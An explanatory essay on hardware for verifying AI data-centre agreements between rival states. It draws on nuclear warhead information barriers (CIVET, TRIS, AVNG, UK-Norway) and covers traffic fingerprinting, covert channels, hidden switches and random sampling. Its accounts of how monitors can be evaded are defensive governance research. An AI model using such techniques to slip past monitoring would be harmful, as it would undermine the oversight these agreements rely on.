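# Verification equipment for AI data centres that neither the developer nor the inspector has to trust blindly

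## Why is it hard to build a monitor that both sides can rely on?

Verification equipment is hardware that lets one party to an agreement check what another party does. Arms-control engineers have worked on it for decades, mainly on devices that could confirm a nuclear warhead is genuine without revealing its design. Researchers have recently begun to design similar equipment for AI data centres, the buildings full of specialised chips where companies and governments develop and run AI models. It would serve rivals who each want proof that the other is keeping an agreement but won't open their own files in exchange.

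Suppose two rival states have agreed to limits on AI. One builds a monitoring device, and the other installs it in its own data centre, on the cables that connect the computers there to the outside world, so that all traffic in and out passes through it. The device sends its builder a short fingerprint of each stretch of traffic, and it should send nothing else. The builder can later pick some of the fingerprints and ask the data centre's owner to account for the traffic behind them. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) specified such a device in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, for data centres with around 100,000 AI chips or more. They estimated that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

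The data centre's owner has to worry that a monitor attached to its most sensitive cables is a spying device. The monitor's builder has to worry that the owner has tampered with it or found a way to get information past it. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assumes the worst case, in which each party is a government working with all the companies in its country. One government is trying to run forbidden work unnoticed, and the other is trying to steal models, code and training data.

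The host is the party whose equipment and secrets are under inspection, and the inspector is the party that checks the host's declaration. Nuclear papers often call the inspector the "monitoring party", while AI papers tend to call the host the "prover" and the inspector the "verifier".

No AI agreement uses such verification equipment today. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). In November their presidents agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI, but neither side has explained how that will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The technology is not ready either. In 2025 *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) judged that states could not yet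 verify compliance with rules about the computations in each other's data centres, but probably could after five years of serious effort. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) still describes mechanisms of varying maturity that need more research, testing and contact with public authorities.

### What there is to inspect

AI models run on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that do many simple calculations at once, or on similar chips designed only for AI. Developers link thousands of these chips into a cluster that works like one large computer. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and equates a 10-megawatt facility with roughly 10,000 H100s, a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia. Inside a cluster, a very fast network carries intermediate results between chips. The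 box in the example is installed on the much slower links that connect the cluster to its users and the rest of the world.

Clusters mainly do training and inference. In training, the chips adjust a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, until it performs well. In inference, they use the finished weights to answer requests. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying for the training, so developers guard them closely. Requests and answers are also sensitive because they contain customers' private and commercial information. In the arrangement that Cankaya and colleagues illustrate, the box sits behind the point where the data centre decrypts this traffic, so requests and answers pass through the box in readable form.

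How much the inspector needs to know depends on the rule. An agreement might limit the scale of training, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose for a coalition led by the United States and China. It might allow only models that have passed agreed safety tests, or ban uses such as fraud and help with biological weapons. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses bans on certain lines of AI research, with software that screens the content of all inference for signs of that research. It also discusses limits on AI-generated text in training data.

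A running total of computing power might be enough to check a limit on training. Cankaya argues that it reveals little about compliance with other rules, and that the hardest violation to catch is an approved model secretly used for a forbidden task. Totals cannot distinguish this from permitted use, so some part of the system has to examine individual requests and answers, which the host wants to keep private. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff, in which the openness that would demonstrate compliance also makes a state less secure.

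### Two kinds of assurance, one device

In what nuclear engineers call certification, the host satisfies itself that a device is safe to use and reveals nothing beyond what the parties agreed. In authentication, the inspector satisfies itself that the device gives true results and that nobody has altered it. In *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, Brotz reduces both to the same test, which is that the device must do what the parties agreed and have no additional function. The host looks for extra functions that would leak information, while the inspector looks for ones that would falsify the results.

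*Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) points out that the host's need to protect its secrets and the inspector's need to trust the readings are each fairly easy to meet alone. A host that didn't have to satisfy an inspector could build the device itself, or let no information out of it at all. An inspector that didn't have to protect the host's secrets could bring its own instrument, read it directly and take it apart afterwards. In practice, when nothing is secret, both parties can measure nuclear waste or spent fuel with ordinary radiation instruments and see all the relevant results.

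When a monitor measures a secret object, both the host and the inspector want to be the last to examine the monitor in private, and only one can be. If the host examines and certifies it first, the inspector will want to examine it alone afterwards, since the host may have changed something. But once the inspector has been alone with it, the host can no longer rely on the certification and will want to examine it again. *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* (Tolk, 2007) makes the host's requirement a formal rule: after certification, only trusted people may be alone with the equipment.

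Joint testing in full view of both sides is not enough to show that a device can be trusted. Tolk warns of a "hidden switch" that makes a device behave correctly in tests and give altered results in real use, and that performance tests will not detect. Buying an ordinary commercial instrument does not solve the problem either. Brotz counts whoever last had sole control of a device as its supplier, so a commercial instrument that the host has kept ready for the visit counts as the host's. MacArthur and colleagues propose instead that the host certify several identical copies and that the inspector choose among them at random.

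Keeping the monitor in the host's building gives the host an advantage, because the inspector can hardly maintain a chain of custody there (an unbroken record, backed by seals or guards, of who could have touched the monitor).

Even once access is settled, the inspector still has to learn something from the monitor. Warhead designers use an information barrier, a combination of hardware, software and procedures that lets a device measure something secret and show only an agreed, non-secret answer. MacArthur and colleagues observe that a barrier that protects the host's secrets extremely well is equally effective at hiding from the inspector anything that could confirm the host's declaration. The parties must therefore let some information through, such as whether a quantity is above a threshold. The less they let through, the less the inspector can judge from the answer itself, and the more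 the inspector has to rely on authenticating the device that produced it.

### "Total" and "appropriate" confidence

On paper, the host requires more assurance than the inspector. MacArthur and colleagues write that the host requires total confidence in certification, while the inspector requires only "appropriate" confidence in authentication. The difference makes some sense, because a state cannot take back a leaked secret, whereas an inspector who misses a violation this month may find it the next. Governments have also defended the lower standard in public. In 1988 testimony about a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, quoted by Harack and colleagues, US Secretary of State George Shultz said there is "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification".

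MacArthur and colleagues name two facts that offset the host's advantage. Most treaties are reciprocal, so the host of one inspection will be the inspector at a later one and has reason not to exploit its position. Either side can also veto the equipment's design, so a device that satisfies only the host will never be used.

Both facts also apply to AI, but they help less than one might hope. Reciprocity restrains parties that have similar things to lose, but a state well ahead in AI would be risking more valuable model weights than its rival. Brotz notes that in agreements among many states, a party may inspect others without ever hosting an inspection. The veto protects an inspector from a bad device, but using it leaves the agreement without a device. MacArthur and colleagues also assumed that both parties were committed to the treaty and wanted it to succeed, whereas the AI designs are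 based on a less trusting view of the parties.

### Commitments and covert channels

The fingerprints in the example are commitments, which are short strings that hide the data but can later prove that nobody has changed it. They are usually computed with a hash function, a public procedure that turns data of any length into a string of fixed length.

Suppose Anna wants to prove on Sunday that she predicted Saturday's football score, without telling Ben her prediction in advance. On Friday she writes "Lisbon wins 2–1", adds a long string of random characters, and runs the whole text through a hash function. She gives Ben the result, which is a string of, say, 64 characters. On Sunday she shows him the text, and he runs the same function and gets the same result. If she had changed the 2 to a 3, he would have got an entirely different result, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second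 text that gives the same one. Without the random characters, Ben could discover her prediction early by hashing every plausible score until one matched.

In the data centre the host is in Anna's position. It keeps the traffic and the inspector keeps the fingerprints. The inspector can later demand the data behind any fingerprint, to be examined in a place that does not disclose the data. A commitment proves only that the data have not changed since it was made, so the original record could still be incomplete. If the host computes the fingerprints, it can leave out the traffic from forbidden work. If the inspector's box computes them, the host's readable data pass through a rival's electronics, and the host needs assurance that only fingerprints come out. The device that computes the fingerprints therefore still needs certification and authentication, though it can be much simpler than one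 that has to understand the traffic.

A box that sends only fingerprints might still leak information through the way it sends them. A covert channel is any unintended way of passing information out of a monitored system. Cankaya and colleagues distinguish two kinds. Side channels use a physical property that the observer is not watching, such as the timing of signals or the polarisation of light in a fibre. Steganography hides a message inside ordinary-looking content, and their example is a text in which the second character of every word spells out another message. A host could use a covert channel to send the results of undeclared work past the box, and an inspector could use one to extract the host's secrets along with the fingerprints. For the host's traffic, the design has to prevent only a *significant* amount of information from being hidden, rather than any at all.

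### Cheats who fear detection

Stopping every conceivable attack by a hostile state would be extremely expensive and may be impossible. Designers of AI verification therefore borrow a milder assumption from cryptography. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2007) describes a party that will cheat by any available means, but only if it expects to stay undetected. Aumann and Lindell thought this was realistic in much of business, politics and diplomacy, where people can't be relied on to be honest but can be expected to fear embarrassment. A protocol meets their definition of security if it detects any attempt to cheat with at least a certain probability, which they call the deterrence factor (ε), even if it doesn't prevent cheating.

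This guarantee takes far less computation to achieve. In the main example, one party prepares several scrambled copies of a computation, and the other opens all but one, chosen at random, to check them. The parties then use the remaining copy. The chance of catching a cheater, ε, is 1/2 with two copies and 9/10 with ten. Under the mildest variant of the definition, the two-copy version needs only twice the work of a protocol that guards only against snooping, and much less than any protocol then known against a party that doesn't care about being caught.

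For a data centre, the same reasoning allows the inspector to check a sample. If a fraction p of the host's records is false and the inspector challenges k fingerprints at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 challenges have a 96 per cent chance of exposing a host that misreports 0.1 per cent of its records, regardless of the total volume of traffic. Smaller frauds mostly escape, and if one record in a million is false, the same number of challenges detects the fraud only about 0.3 per cent of the time. They accept this in principle, because they want evasion to be either very likely to be detected or too small to matter, but they leave open how much secret computing would matter.

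Detection deters cheating only if getting caught has consequences. According to Cankaya, a party stays honest when the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain from cheating. If the chance of detection is 50%, the loss must be more than twice the gain. A state may not be deterred if it expects a decisive advantage from cheating, is about to leave the agreement anyway, or can blame a malfunction. A mismatched fingerprint can result from fraud or from a cosmic ray flipping a bit in memory, so an inspector who treated every mismatch as a violation would soon wreck the agreement.

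The assumption also suits the inspector better than the host. Aumann and Lindell state that a party who risks cheating may gain access to the other party's private information. An inspector has probably done enough if it catches a host on the third attempt to cheat, but if the inspector is the one cheating, the host may already have lost its weights by then.

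## How did warhead information barriers answer without showing the measurement?

In a typical information barrier, a machine in a closed cabinet takes a full measurement of the warhead and compares it with a standard both sides agreed on. The machine shows the result as a light or a short message and erases all the other data.

Plutonium and uranium emit gamma rays, and each isotope (a variety of an element with its own atomic mass) emits them at characteristic energies. A gamma spectrum, which counts the rays at each energy, therefore shows which isotopes an object contains and in what proportions. Neutron counts allow an estimate of the mass of plutonium. Inspectors routinely use both measurements. According to *Attribute Measurement Systems Prototypes and Equipment in the United States* (Langner, Landry and colleagues, 2001), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects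 civil nuclear material worldwide, can use its standard instruments even on material that the military no longer needs, if that material is in an unclassified form. If the material still has secret characteristics, the same instruments would reveal them.

Earlier missile treaties mostly avoided the problem. Inspectors did bring their own radiation equipment (Seager, Mitchell and colleagues, *Trusted Radiation Identification System*, 2001). But US-Russian agreements count warheads only indirectly, by the missiles, submarines and bombers that carry them (Yan and Glaser, *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*). A treaty that limited all warheads, including those in storage, would require inspectors to check them one by one.

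Close, MacArthur and Nicholas (2001), in *Information Barriers*, recommend measuring as accurately as possible and then hiding the numbers. They advise against using a deliberately crude instrument instead, because a less precise measurement makes false conclusions more likely. MacArthur, in *Attribute Verification and Information Barriers*, writes more bluntly that any useful radiation measurement of a secret object gives a secret result.

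The idea predates the term "information barrier" and came from uranium enrichment plants, whose operators had commercial secrets to protect. In 1980 six countries with gas-centrifuge technology began working with inspectors on ways to check such plants without exposing the centrifuges. One product was an instrument that measured the enrichment of uranium gas through the wall of a pipe. As Close and colleagues recount, it had a "show" mode for calibration away from the plant and a "hide" mode for use inside it. In "hide" mode it reported that low-enriched uranium was confirmed, that it was not confirmed, or that the pipe appeared to be empty. The instrument kept no record of the measurement.

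### From the detector to the light

In August 2000 three US laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Pacific Northwest) demonstrated a barrier system that White (2012) describes in *Review of Prior U.S. Attribute Measurement Systems*. Two germanium detectors recorded gamma rays from the object, and a counter large enough to hold a 30-gallon drum recorded neutrons. Each detector had its own small computer, which processed only that detector's data.

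These computers sent their results to another one, the computational block, which combined them and compared them with agreed thresholds. One threshold required the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 to be below 0.1 for the plutonium to count as weapons-grade. If the measured ratio were 0.06 (an invented figure), the block would output a "yes", and the inspector would see the same green light as for 0.03 or 0.09. The last component on the secret side, the data barrier, let only these yes-or-no results through to the display. The whole measurement, which covered six yes-or-no questions, took about an hour.

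Tolk warns that even the length of a measurement can reveal information, since a short counting time would indicate a stronger source. Sastre (1988) had already proposed a fixed duration for this reason in *CIVET a Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology*. The machine of 2000 also had a mechanical iris on each gamma detector, which evened out the count rate across sources.

The information barrier kept readings only in volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. At the end of a measurement, it erased the raw data, the intermediate results and the final numbers. A module called the security watchdog supplied power to the rest of the system. If anyone opened the shielded cabinet during a secret measurement, the watchdog cut the power, which erased the readings.

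Sandia National Laboratories restricted the output even more tightly in its Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS). It has a "red" computer for secret data and a physically identical "black" one for the operator, separated by a steel plate. Once secret data are present, Seager and colleagues allow only whole-number codes to pass between the two, as light signals through pinholes in the plate. The black computer looks up each code and displays the fixed message stored under it. The red computer therefore cannot send its own text or a spectrum to the display. The black computer is there so that no single failure can release secret information.

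### A public machine with secret data

The design of a barrier system can be public because it doesn't reveal what the system measures, as long as the system contains no secrets before it takes a measurement. MacArthur states that the data may be classified but the measuring system is not, and that this is necessary for all parties to know the full design. If the system tests against thresholds, those are unclassified too. Langner and colleagues require that the parties be able to calibrate the detectors with unclassified material.

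An open design also lets operators run the same machine in two modes. In the open mode, both sides measure known, unclassified samples with monitors connected and see the actual numbers. In the secure mode, the operators disconnect the monitors and close the cabinet, so only the lights are visible. They can then measure a known sample again and check whether the lights agree with the earlier numbers. MacArthur adds that this is most convincing if the computers that collect the data demonstrably work the same way in both modes.

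A machine that has made a secret measurement may no longer be accessible, even though its design stays public. In *Use of Information Barriers to Protect Classified Information* (1998), MacArthur, Johnson and colleagues consider a machine that needs repair after measuring a warhead. The host still treats the detector and processor as secret after the warhead is gone, so the manufacturer's technicians will probably not be allowed near them. Volatile memory helps, because a part with no permanent storage is more likely to become unclassified again, but MacArthur and colleagues doubted that every component could be cleared this way.

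### Attributes and templates

An attribute is a property that a genuine item should have, such as a plutonium mass above an agreed threshold. The attributes tested in the 2000 demonstration were the presence of plutonium, a weapons-grade isotope ratio, a mass above 500 grams, the time since chemical separation, the absence of plutonium oxide, and rough symmetry. The inspector saw a light for each attribute.

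This approach needs no secret reference data, and the parties can test the equipment on an unclassified standard. It also works for different types of warhead that share some features but, as Yan and Glaser observe, it cannot identify the type. A full row of green lights shows that a container holds an object with the agreed properties. If the parties chose those properties poorly, objects other than warheads could also have them.

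The thresholds make the answers vaguer still. A threshold close to the true mass would almost disclose it, so the parties need a gap between the two, and measurement error can make that gap larger. In *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) and Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS)*, Seager (2007) warns that Sandia's portable attribute system, which estimates a minimum mass with a single detector, may need a threshold considerably lower than the actual mass. Yan and Glaser found broad agreement on basic attributes such as the presence of plutonium, but none on the exact thresholds.

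A template is a recorded signature of a reference item. To make one, TRIS measures the background radiation and then the reference item, sorts the gamma rays into 17 energy bands, and subtracts the background. When the host later declares another item to be of the same type, TRIS repeats the measurement and compares the new set of numbers with the template. Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020) count 16 bands in *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* and find it remarkable that so few numbers are enough.

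The comparison uses a standard statistic, the reduced chi-square. For each band, the machine takes the difference between the item and the template, squares it, and divides it by the variance expected in that band. The statistic is roughly the average of the results:

χ²ᵣ ≈ (1/n) Σ (mᵢ − tᵢ)² / σᵢ²

Here n is the number of bands, mᵢ the measurement in band i, tᵢ the template value and σᵢ² the expected variance. If the measurements differ from the template values only by chance, the result is close to 1. TRIS confirms the item if the result is below 4. The variance allows for ordinary differences in isotopes between items of the same type, because otherwise genuine warheads would often fail.

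*Template Measurement Approach* (Tewell, 2014) concludes that engineers need to measure many items, of the same and different types, to find out how tight the tolerance can be. At Pantex, the Texas plant where the United States assembles and dismantles nuclear weapons, a demonstration of three template systems found that different weapons and components had clearly distinguishable signatures, but identifying an individual weapon was very difficult.

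Matching a template is a stricter test than passing a few thresholds, and experts generally consider it harder to cheat. But the template is probably secret too, and someone has to keep it safe between inspections. TRIS uses a digital signature to protect it against substitution. The red computer combines a random number from the host with one from the inspector to make a private signing key that neither side can work out alone. This key disappears when the power goes off. Before each comparison, the machine checks the signature using a matching public key, which both sides may know.

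### How does anyone know that the reference item is genuine?

The signature proves only that a template has not changed since the machine made it. If the host presented a dummy as the reference item (the "golden warhead"), genuine warheads would fail the comparison and further dummies would pass. Yan and Glaser call the authenticity of the reference item the most fundamental challenge for templates.

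Their remedy is to choose the reference item at random from the declared weapons, on deployed missiles or elsewhere in the arsenal. Missiles seem the better source because a state that put dummies on them would weaken its own deterrent. The state also could not know in advance which weapon the inspector would pick. Tewell likewise suggests measuring a warhead when the host removes it from its delivery vehicle. The inspector would still need to follow the warhead from the missile to the detector, and the argument is weaker for warheads that a state keeps only in storage.

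Tewell also lists attribute measurements as a way to establish a template. The machine would first test whether the proposed reference item has the agreed properties, and record its signature only if it does. This rules out crude dummies, but the reference item is only as trustworthy as the attribute tests, which have loose thresholds.

Yan and Glaser report a broad consensus that templates suit large numbers of items of one type, while attributes suit mixed items with similar features. For complete weapons, they see attributes mainly as a complement to templates. In the 1990s, however, most research moved from templates to attributes, partly because of unresolved worry about the sensitivity of templates and partly because of a plan to verify the origin of plutonium that Russia would store at Mayak.

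### CIVET and TRIS

In December 1988 Sastre, at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, imagined an impartial inspector who may examine everything but report only a single bit, contraband or no contraband, and whose memory is then reliably erased. He thought both sides should accept such an inspector in principle, but called the scenario "totally unrealistic". His proposal, Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology (CIVET), replaced the inspector with a computer that had no permanent memory for its readings.

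*Study of the CIVET Design of a Trusted Processor for Non-intrusive Measurements* (Vanier, Zuhoski and colleagues, 2001) describes CIVET, a prototype that Brookhaven built in the early 1990s. The laboratory first planned to image the object but soon switched to gamma spectra. The processor was a single custom-made circuit board with no operating system, and all its memory was on four removable cards. *Building a dedicated information barrier system for warhead and sensitive item verification* (Zuhoski, Indusi and Vanier, 1999) reports that CIVET verified real warheads and warhead components in US Energy and Defense Department exercises. By 2001, a Russian team led by the All-Russian Research Institute of Automatics was studying the design for possible use in Russian systems.

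In 1994 Pantex began using a Sandia instrument to routinely confirm the identity of weapon components in containers by their gamma spectra. The instrument did not have to hide anything from a foreign inspector. In 1997 Sandia demonstrated a version for arms control, the Radiation Inspection System, at Los Alamos and Pantex. The demonstration showed that template matching could work without revealing classified information. But the system's only information barrier was an unclassified display. It had no tamper protection, and it ran on a laptop, which is hard to inspect.

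Its successor was TRIS. *Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System* (Merkle, Weber and colleagues, 2010) dates its development to 1999–2001, which fits Seager's "FY00 and FY01" because the US fiscal year 2000 began in October 1999. TRIS took its barrier from Sandia's attribute system, which the laboratory had tested at Pantex in 1999. Yan and Glaser describe TRIS as a modified CIVET, but Sandia's own paper does not. In tests at Pantex, TRIS reliably identified various types of real weapons and components. Sandia completed a second generation in 2011, and *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)* (Hamel, Hammon and colleagues, 2024) presents a third, which keeps the templates and the split between red and black.

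### From the Trilateral Initiative to a Russian machine

In the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA looked for a way to let the agency verify plutonium from weapons while it was still in a classified form. US laboratories gave a first demonstration at Livermore in December 1997, using standard radiation instruments and a barrier made entirely of software. The three parties discussed it over the following year and agreed that they needed something more robust.

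In June 1999 Los Alamos showed a prototype with shielded enclosures, red and green lights, and interlocks that cut the power. It tested for the presence of plutonium, a weapons-grade isotope ratio, and mass. Its builders deliberately used different technical solutions to stimulate discussion, so one analyser was an ordinary Windows desktop computer and the other was a small machine with minimal software. White records that the United States never certified this prototype for sensitive items.

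From 14 to 17 August 2000, Los Alamos hosted the Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration (FMTTD), which was outside the Trilateral Initiative but involved some of the same American and Russian experts. In front of a Russian delegation, an information-barrier system measured unclassified plutonium samples and a real component of a US nuclear weapon. The US side had certified the system for this use. It had also documented the system as if Russia were going to authenticate it, but this was only a paper exercise. The demonstration was therefore better evidence that a host could accept an information barrier than that an inspector could.

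Meanwhile, the Trilateral experts had agreed on the requirements for a successor, the AVNG, which would measure neutrons and gamma rays. Russian and American specialists designed it together, and VNIIEF, the Russian weapons institute at Sarov, built it. After the initiative ended, a US-Russian agreement on warhead safety and security funded the rest of the work. In June 2009, VNIIEF demonstrated the AVNG to Russian and American observers over three days.

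*AVNG System Demonstration* (Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, 2010) describes how the Americans followed the demonstration from a conference room elsewhere because the machine was in a secure area. They followed the measurements by telephone each morning and watched the video in the afternoon. To make sure that the video was authentic, they handed over an object each day that nobody could have predicted, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for it in the recording. They also telephoned the operators and asked them to smile and wave at the camera.

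The operators measured sealed plutonium samples of 1 and 3.5 kilograms, one below and one above the AVNG's mass threshold of 2 kilograms. They also measured an "imitator" that gave off neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium. None of the samples was a weapon component. A groove in each container marked its contents as unclassified, and on the third day the operators filled in one groove so that the machine would treat the contents as secret. They removed the external monitor, closed the doors, armed the alarms and measured again. The lights showed the correct result every time. When the operators opened a door during a secure measurement, pressed the emergency button or cut the electricity, the AVNG shut down as designed.

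### The UK-Norway barrier

The next project paired Britain, a nuclear-weapon state, with Norway, which has no nuclear weapons. The two countries made contact in 2006 and began research on a barrier in 2007, according to the UK-Norway Initiative's 2012 presentation, *The United Kingdom – Norway Initiative on the Verification of Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement*. They agreed on one design and built a prototype in each country. Hoibraten (2011) describes a gamma-ray detector and a control unit with two possible outputs, green for fissile material and red for none.

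The prototypes measured cobalt-60, a radioactive metal that is not a weapon material, instead of a warhead. This avoided the risk of spreading sensitive nuclear knowledge, according to the UK government's outline of its verification research. In one exercise, the cobalt stood in for the fissile material in a mock bomb called "Odin". VERTIC, a non-governmental organisation, observed the initiative independently. The engineers later developed the barrier to test plutonium attributes, which *Investigating the method of UK - Norway initiative Information Barrier* (Reistad, Syed and colleagues, 2019) lists as the presence of plutonium-239 and its ratio to plutonium-240.

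## How can both sides check the same device before it is used?

The United States built the barrier system it demonstrated in 2000, and Russia built the AVNG. In both cases the party with the secrets built the device, and the other party had to work out whether its indicator lights showed real results. MacArthur and colleagues call the American system "host-driven" because the host designs, builds and certifies the device, and the inspector then gets an often very limited chance to authenticate it. Most IAEA safeguards inspections are "inspector-driven", meaning that the agency designs, builds and authenticates the instrument, and the inspected state gets the chance to certify it.

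If the inspector brings its own instrument, the main task is certification, which Brotz notes involves the host's groups for facility safety, physical security and information security. If the host supplies the device, the main task is for the inspector to authenticate it. The parties can also each provide some of the components and assemble the device together. Each party then has to be convinced that it can trust the components it did not make.

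Joint work is easy to undo. Under Brotz's rule, the last party with sole control of a device counts as its supplier, so a machine that both sides built together counts as supplied by the host if it then spends a month in the host's storeroom.

Luke (2010), in *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design*, assumes that the host will provide the equipment even under joint development, because the host has to meet its own environmental, health, safety and security rules regardless of the treaty. Russia was likewise going to build the equipment for its plutonium store at Mayak, so that no secrets would reach the American inspectors. Geelhood, Hansen and colleagues (2001), in *Design Guidelines for Authenticable Systems*, set out what the American side would need to trust that equipment. They point out that if the inspector cannot establish that the equipment is credible, it would be much cheaper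 to do without it and trust the host's declaration about the canisters.

A host that insists on supplying the device can accept checks on it in return. In a 2010 exercise, Britain played the host and Norway the inspector. According to the UK government (2012), the host kept the right to supply and operate the equipment but agreed to random selection and a confirmatory inspection.

### Developing the device together

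Design is the easiest part to share because it mostly involves discussion and documents. MacArthur (2011), in *Joint Development*, considers design the most important phase and says true collaboration on construction is difficult. If one party builds the machine, the other can watch, receive an identical machine, build one itself, or choose parts at random from a common stock. Joint tests of nuclear verification equipment need large samples of plutonium or uranium, and getting the testers and the machine to them takes a lot of organising. When something goes wrong in a test, looking for the fault together can increase confidence.

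The AVNG gave Russian and American experts some practice in designing a measurement system together. They met twice a year in the early stages, held monthly conference calls and exchanged emails freely, but Luke still thought they could have communicated more. The project took much too long, partly because of budgets and policy decisions, and staff turnover delayed it further. Its task was also unusually narrow, since the parties had agreed on three properties to measure and assumed from the start that all three needed an information barrier. Without that assumption, Russia would have had to analyse what each measurement might reveal, and the Americans could not have taken part in those discussions. Luke concludes that adversaries can design a measurement system together, but it takes a great deal of work.

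The main benefit of joint design is that each side can build in what it will need later. The host can ask for features that make certification easier, the inspector can do the same for authentication, and both get to know the device well. An open design also helps to convince other countries that the device can work. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) recommends a thorough joint specification that settles which data the device collects, how it analyses them, and every aspect of the hardware and software. The specification should cover the device's whole life, including the host's safety and security rules.

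MacArthur warns that joint development can create a false sense of security. In his view, it can show two parties that a design could work, but not that the machine in front of them follows the design and is working.

### Several copies and a random choice

To find out whether a particular machine follows the design, somebody has to examine it, and both sides want to be the last to do so in private. The 2012 procedure by MacArthur and colleagues gets around this by having several copies. It has six steps:

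1. Both parties develop the design and collaborate as far as they can on building and testing the system. Each receives an identical reference copy, or "gold copy".
2. The host examines several finished copies and certifies them all, so that it would accept any of them for the measurement.
3. The inspector chooses one certified copy at random for the measurement and one or more others to take home. Any copies left over go into storage under joint seal as spares.
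4. In its own laboratory, the inspector runs any test it likes on the copy it took home. The simplest is to see whether the copy exactly matches the documented design.
5. Both parties test the chosen machine in the host's building, probably shortly before the measurement.
6. They use it to measure the declared item.

The first two steps reassure the host. The inspector gains confidence from joint development, the random choice, the laboratory examination and the joint tests. The host is the last to examine the measuring machine in private, while the inspector privately examines an identical one.

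A host that wanted to cheat would not know which copy the inspector would take home. If it altered every copy, the inspector's laboratory would receive an altered one, but if it altered only one, the inspector might not choose that copy for the measurement. MacArthur and colleagues do not calculate how likely the procedure is to expose a cheating host, which would depend on the number of copies and how good the laboratory is at finding alterations.

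Each side also has to maintain a chain of custody. The host must be able to account for the measuring machine from certification until the inspection, or the certification lapses. Once the choice is made, the inspector must keep track of the measuring machine until the inspection and of the other copy until it reaches the laboratory. The measuring machine is harder to track because it stays in the host's building.

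In *Random Selection as a Confidence-Building Tool* (2010), MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues warned against treating random selection as a cure-all, because it does not itself authenticate anything. It moves the examination from the host's building, where time and access are short, to a laboratory where the inspector may have enough of both to reverse-engineer all the hardware and software. The result applies to the machine used for measurement only if the two copies were identical when the inspector chose them and have stayed identical since.

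The 2010 paper therefore recommends building the machine from small modules. Its example is a neutron detector made of six separate polyethylene slabs. An inspector could take home one slab instead of the whole detector, and a spare slab costs much less than a spare detector. MacArthur and colleagues rank small size above simplicity, because a complicated part is less of a problem if the inspector can take it back to the laboratory. However, very small parts are harder to keep track of.

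Random selection uses up a lot of equipment. Tolk notes that the laboratory tests are often destructive and that the tested sample never goes back into service. Geelhood and colleagues want production runs large enough to cover the working machine, spares, copies for inspection and copies for an archive. Tolk also rules out random selection once a device has measured a sensitive item, so the parties have to make their selection before then.

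Tolk adds "blind buys", in which the buyer purchases parts and software anonymously so that an adversary has no chance to alter them first. The software includes the compiler, which translates source code into the instructions a processor runs. Where possible, the buyer should get enough critical chips for the entire inspection regime at once, preferably from a single production lot, which makes them easier to inspect.

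In the joint tests in step five, the device traditionally measures a radioactive source that is unknown to the device and its designer. For warhead equipment, the sources are kilograms of plutonium or uranium in the host's building, so MacArthur and colleagues find it hard to imagine placing one in the machine without the host knowing which. A pulse generator that imitates the detectors' signals could test everything except the detectors, but in 2012 nobody had studied this in detail.

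The inspector can also supply the copies. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) suggests that the inspector provide n copies of the instruments and let the host take apart n − 2 of them. With ten copies, the host could examine eight as invasively as it liked, and the parties would use the other two interchangeably in the inspection. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) applies the same proposal to a newer apparatus. In this arrangement, the random sample mainly protects the host, who did not build the instruments and needs to know that they leak nothing.

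### Design rules that serve both sides

MacArthur and colleagues found that the two sides want nearly the same machine, even though certification and authentication may seem to require conflicting designs. Both sides want a simple, modular machine with an open design, as few functions as possible, parts that people can inspect, and simple communication between modules. They also want enough documentation for an independent party to build a copy. Neither side accepts "black boxes" from the other, meaning any mechanical, electrical or procedural element of the design that it does not fully understand.

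Some features serve both sides. Shielding against stray radio, light and sound signals, for example, reassures the host that nothing leaks out and the inspector that nobody can send in a signal that changes the result. Geelhood and colleagues call this a two-way information barrier.

Only a few principles matter mainly to one side. The host cares that a failure never releases secrets and that the machine holds nothing secret when switched off. The inspector cares more about seals, tamper-evident enclosures and protection against unauthorised access, which the host needs less because the machine is in the host's own guarded building. Neither side has a reason to oppose the other's requirements.

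Geelhood and colleagues turned the general principles into detailed rules for the Mayak equipment. They prefer two-layer circuit boards, because extra layers hide conductors from the inspector, and they want to be able to photograph both sides of every board. Engineers must make unused connectors unusable. If the design does not need to communicate with its backup power supply, they should choose a model that cannot communicate.

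For software, Geelhood and colleagues want little or no operating system, no unused code, and the complete source code. An overview document would probably not mention a deliberately hidden feature. The source code must contain every feature, hidden or not, provided the inspector can compile it and get exactly the program installed in the machine. Buying software without source code might save a little time or money at first, but the inspector would then face the huge cost of reconstructing that code.

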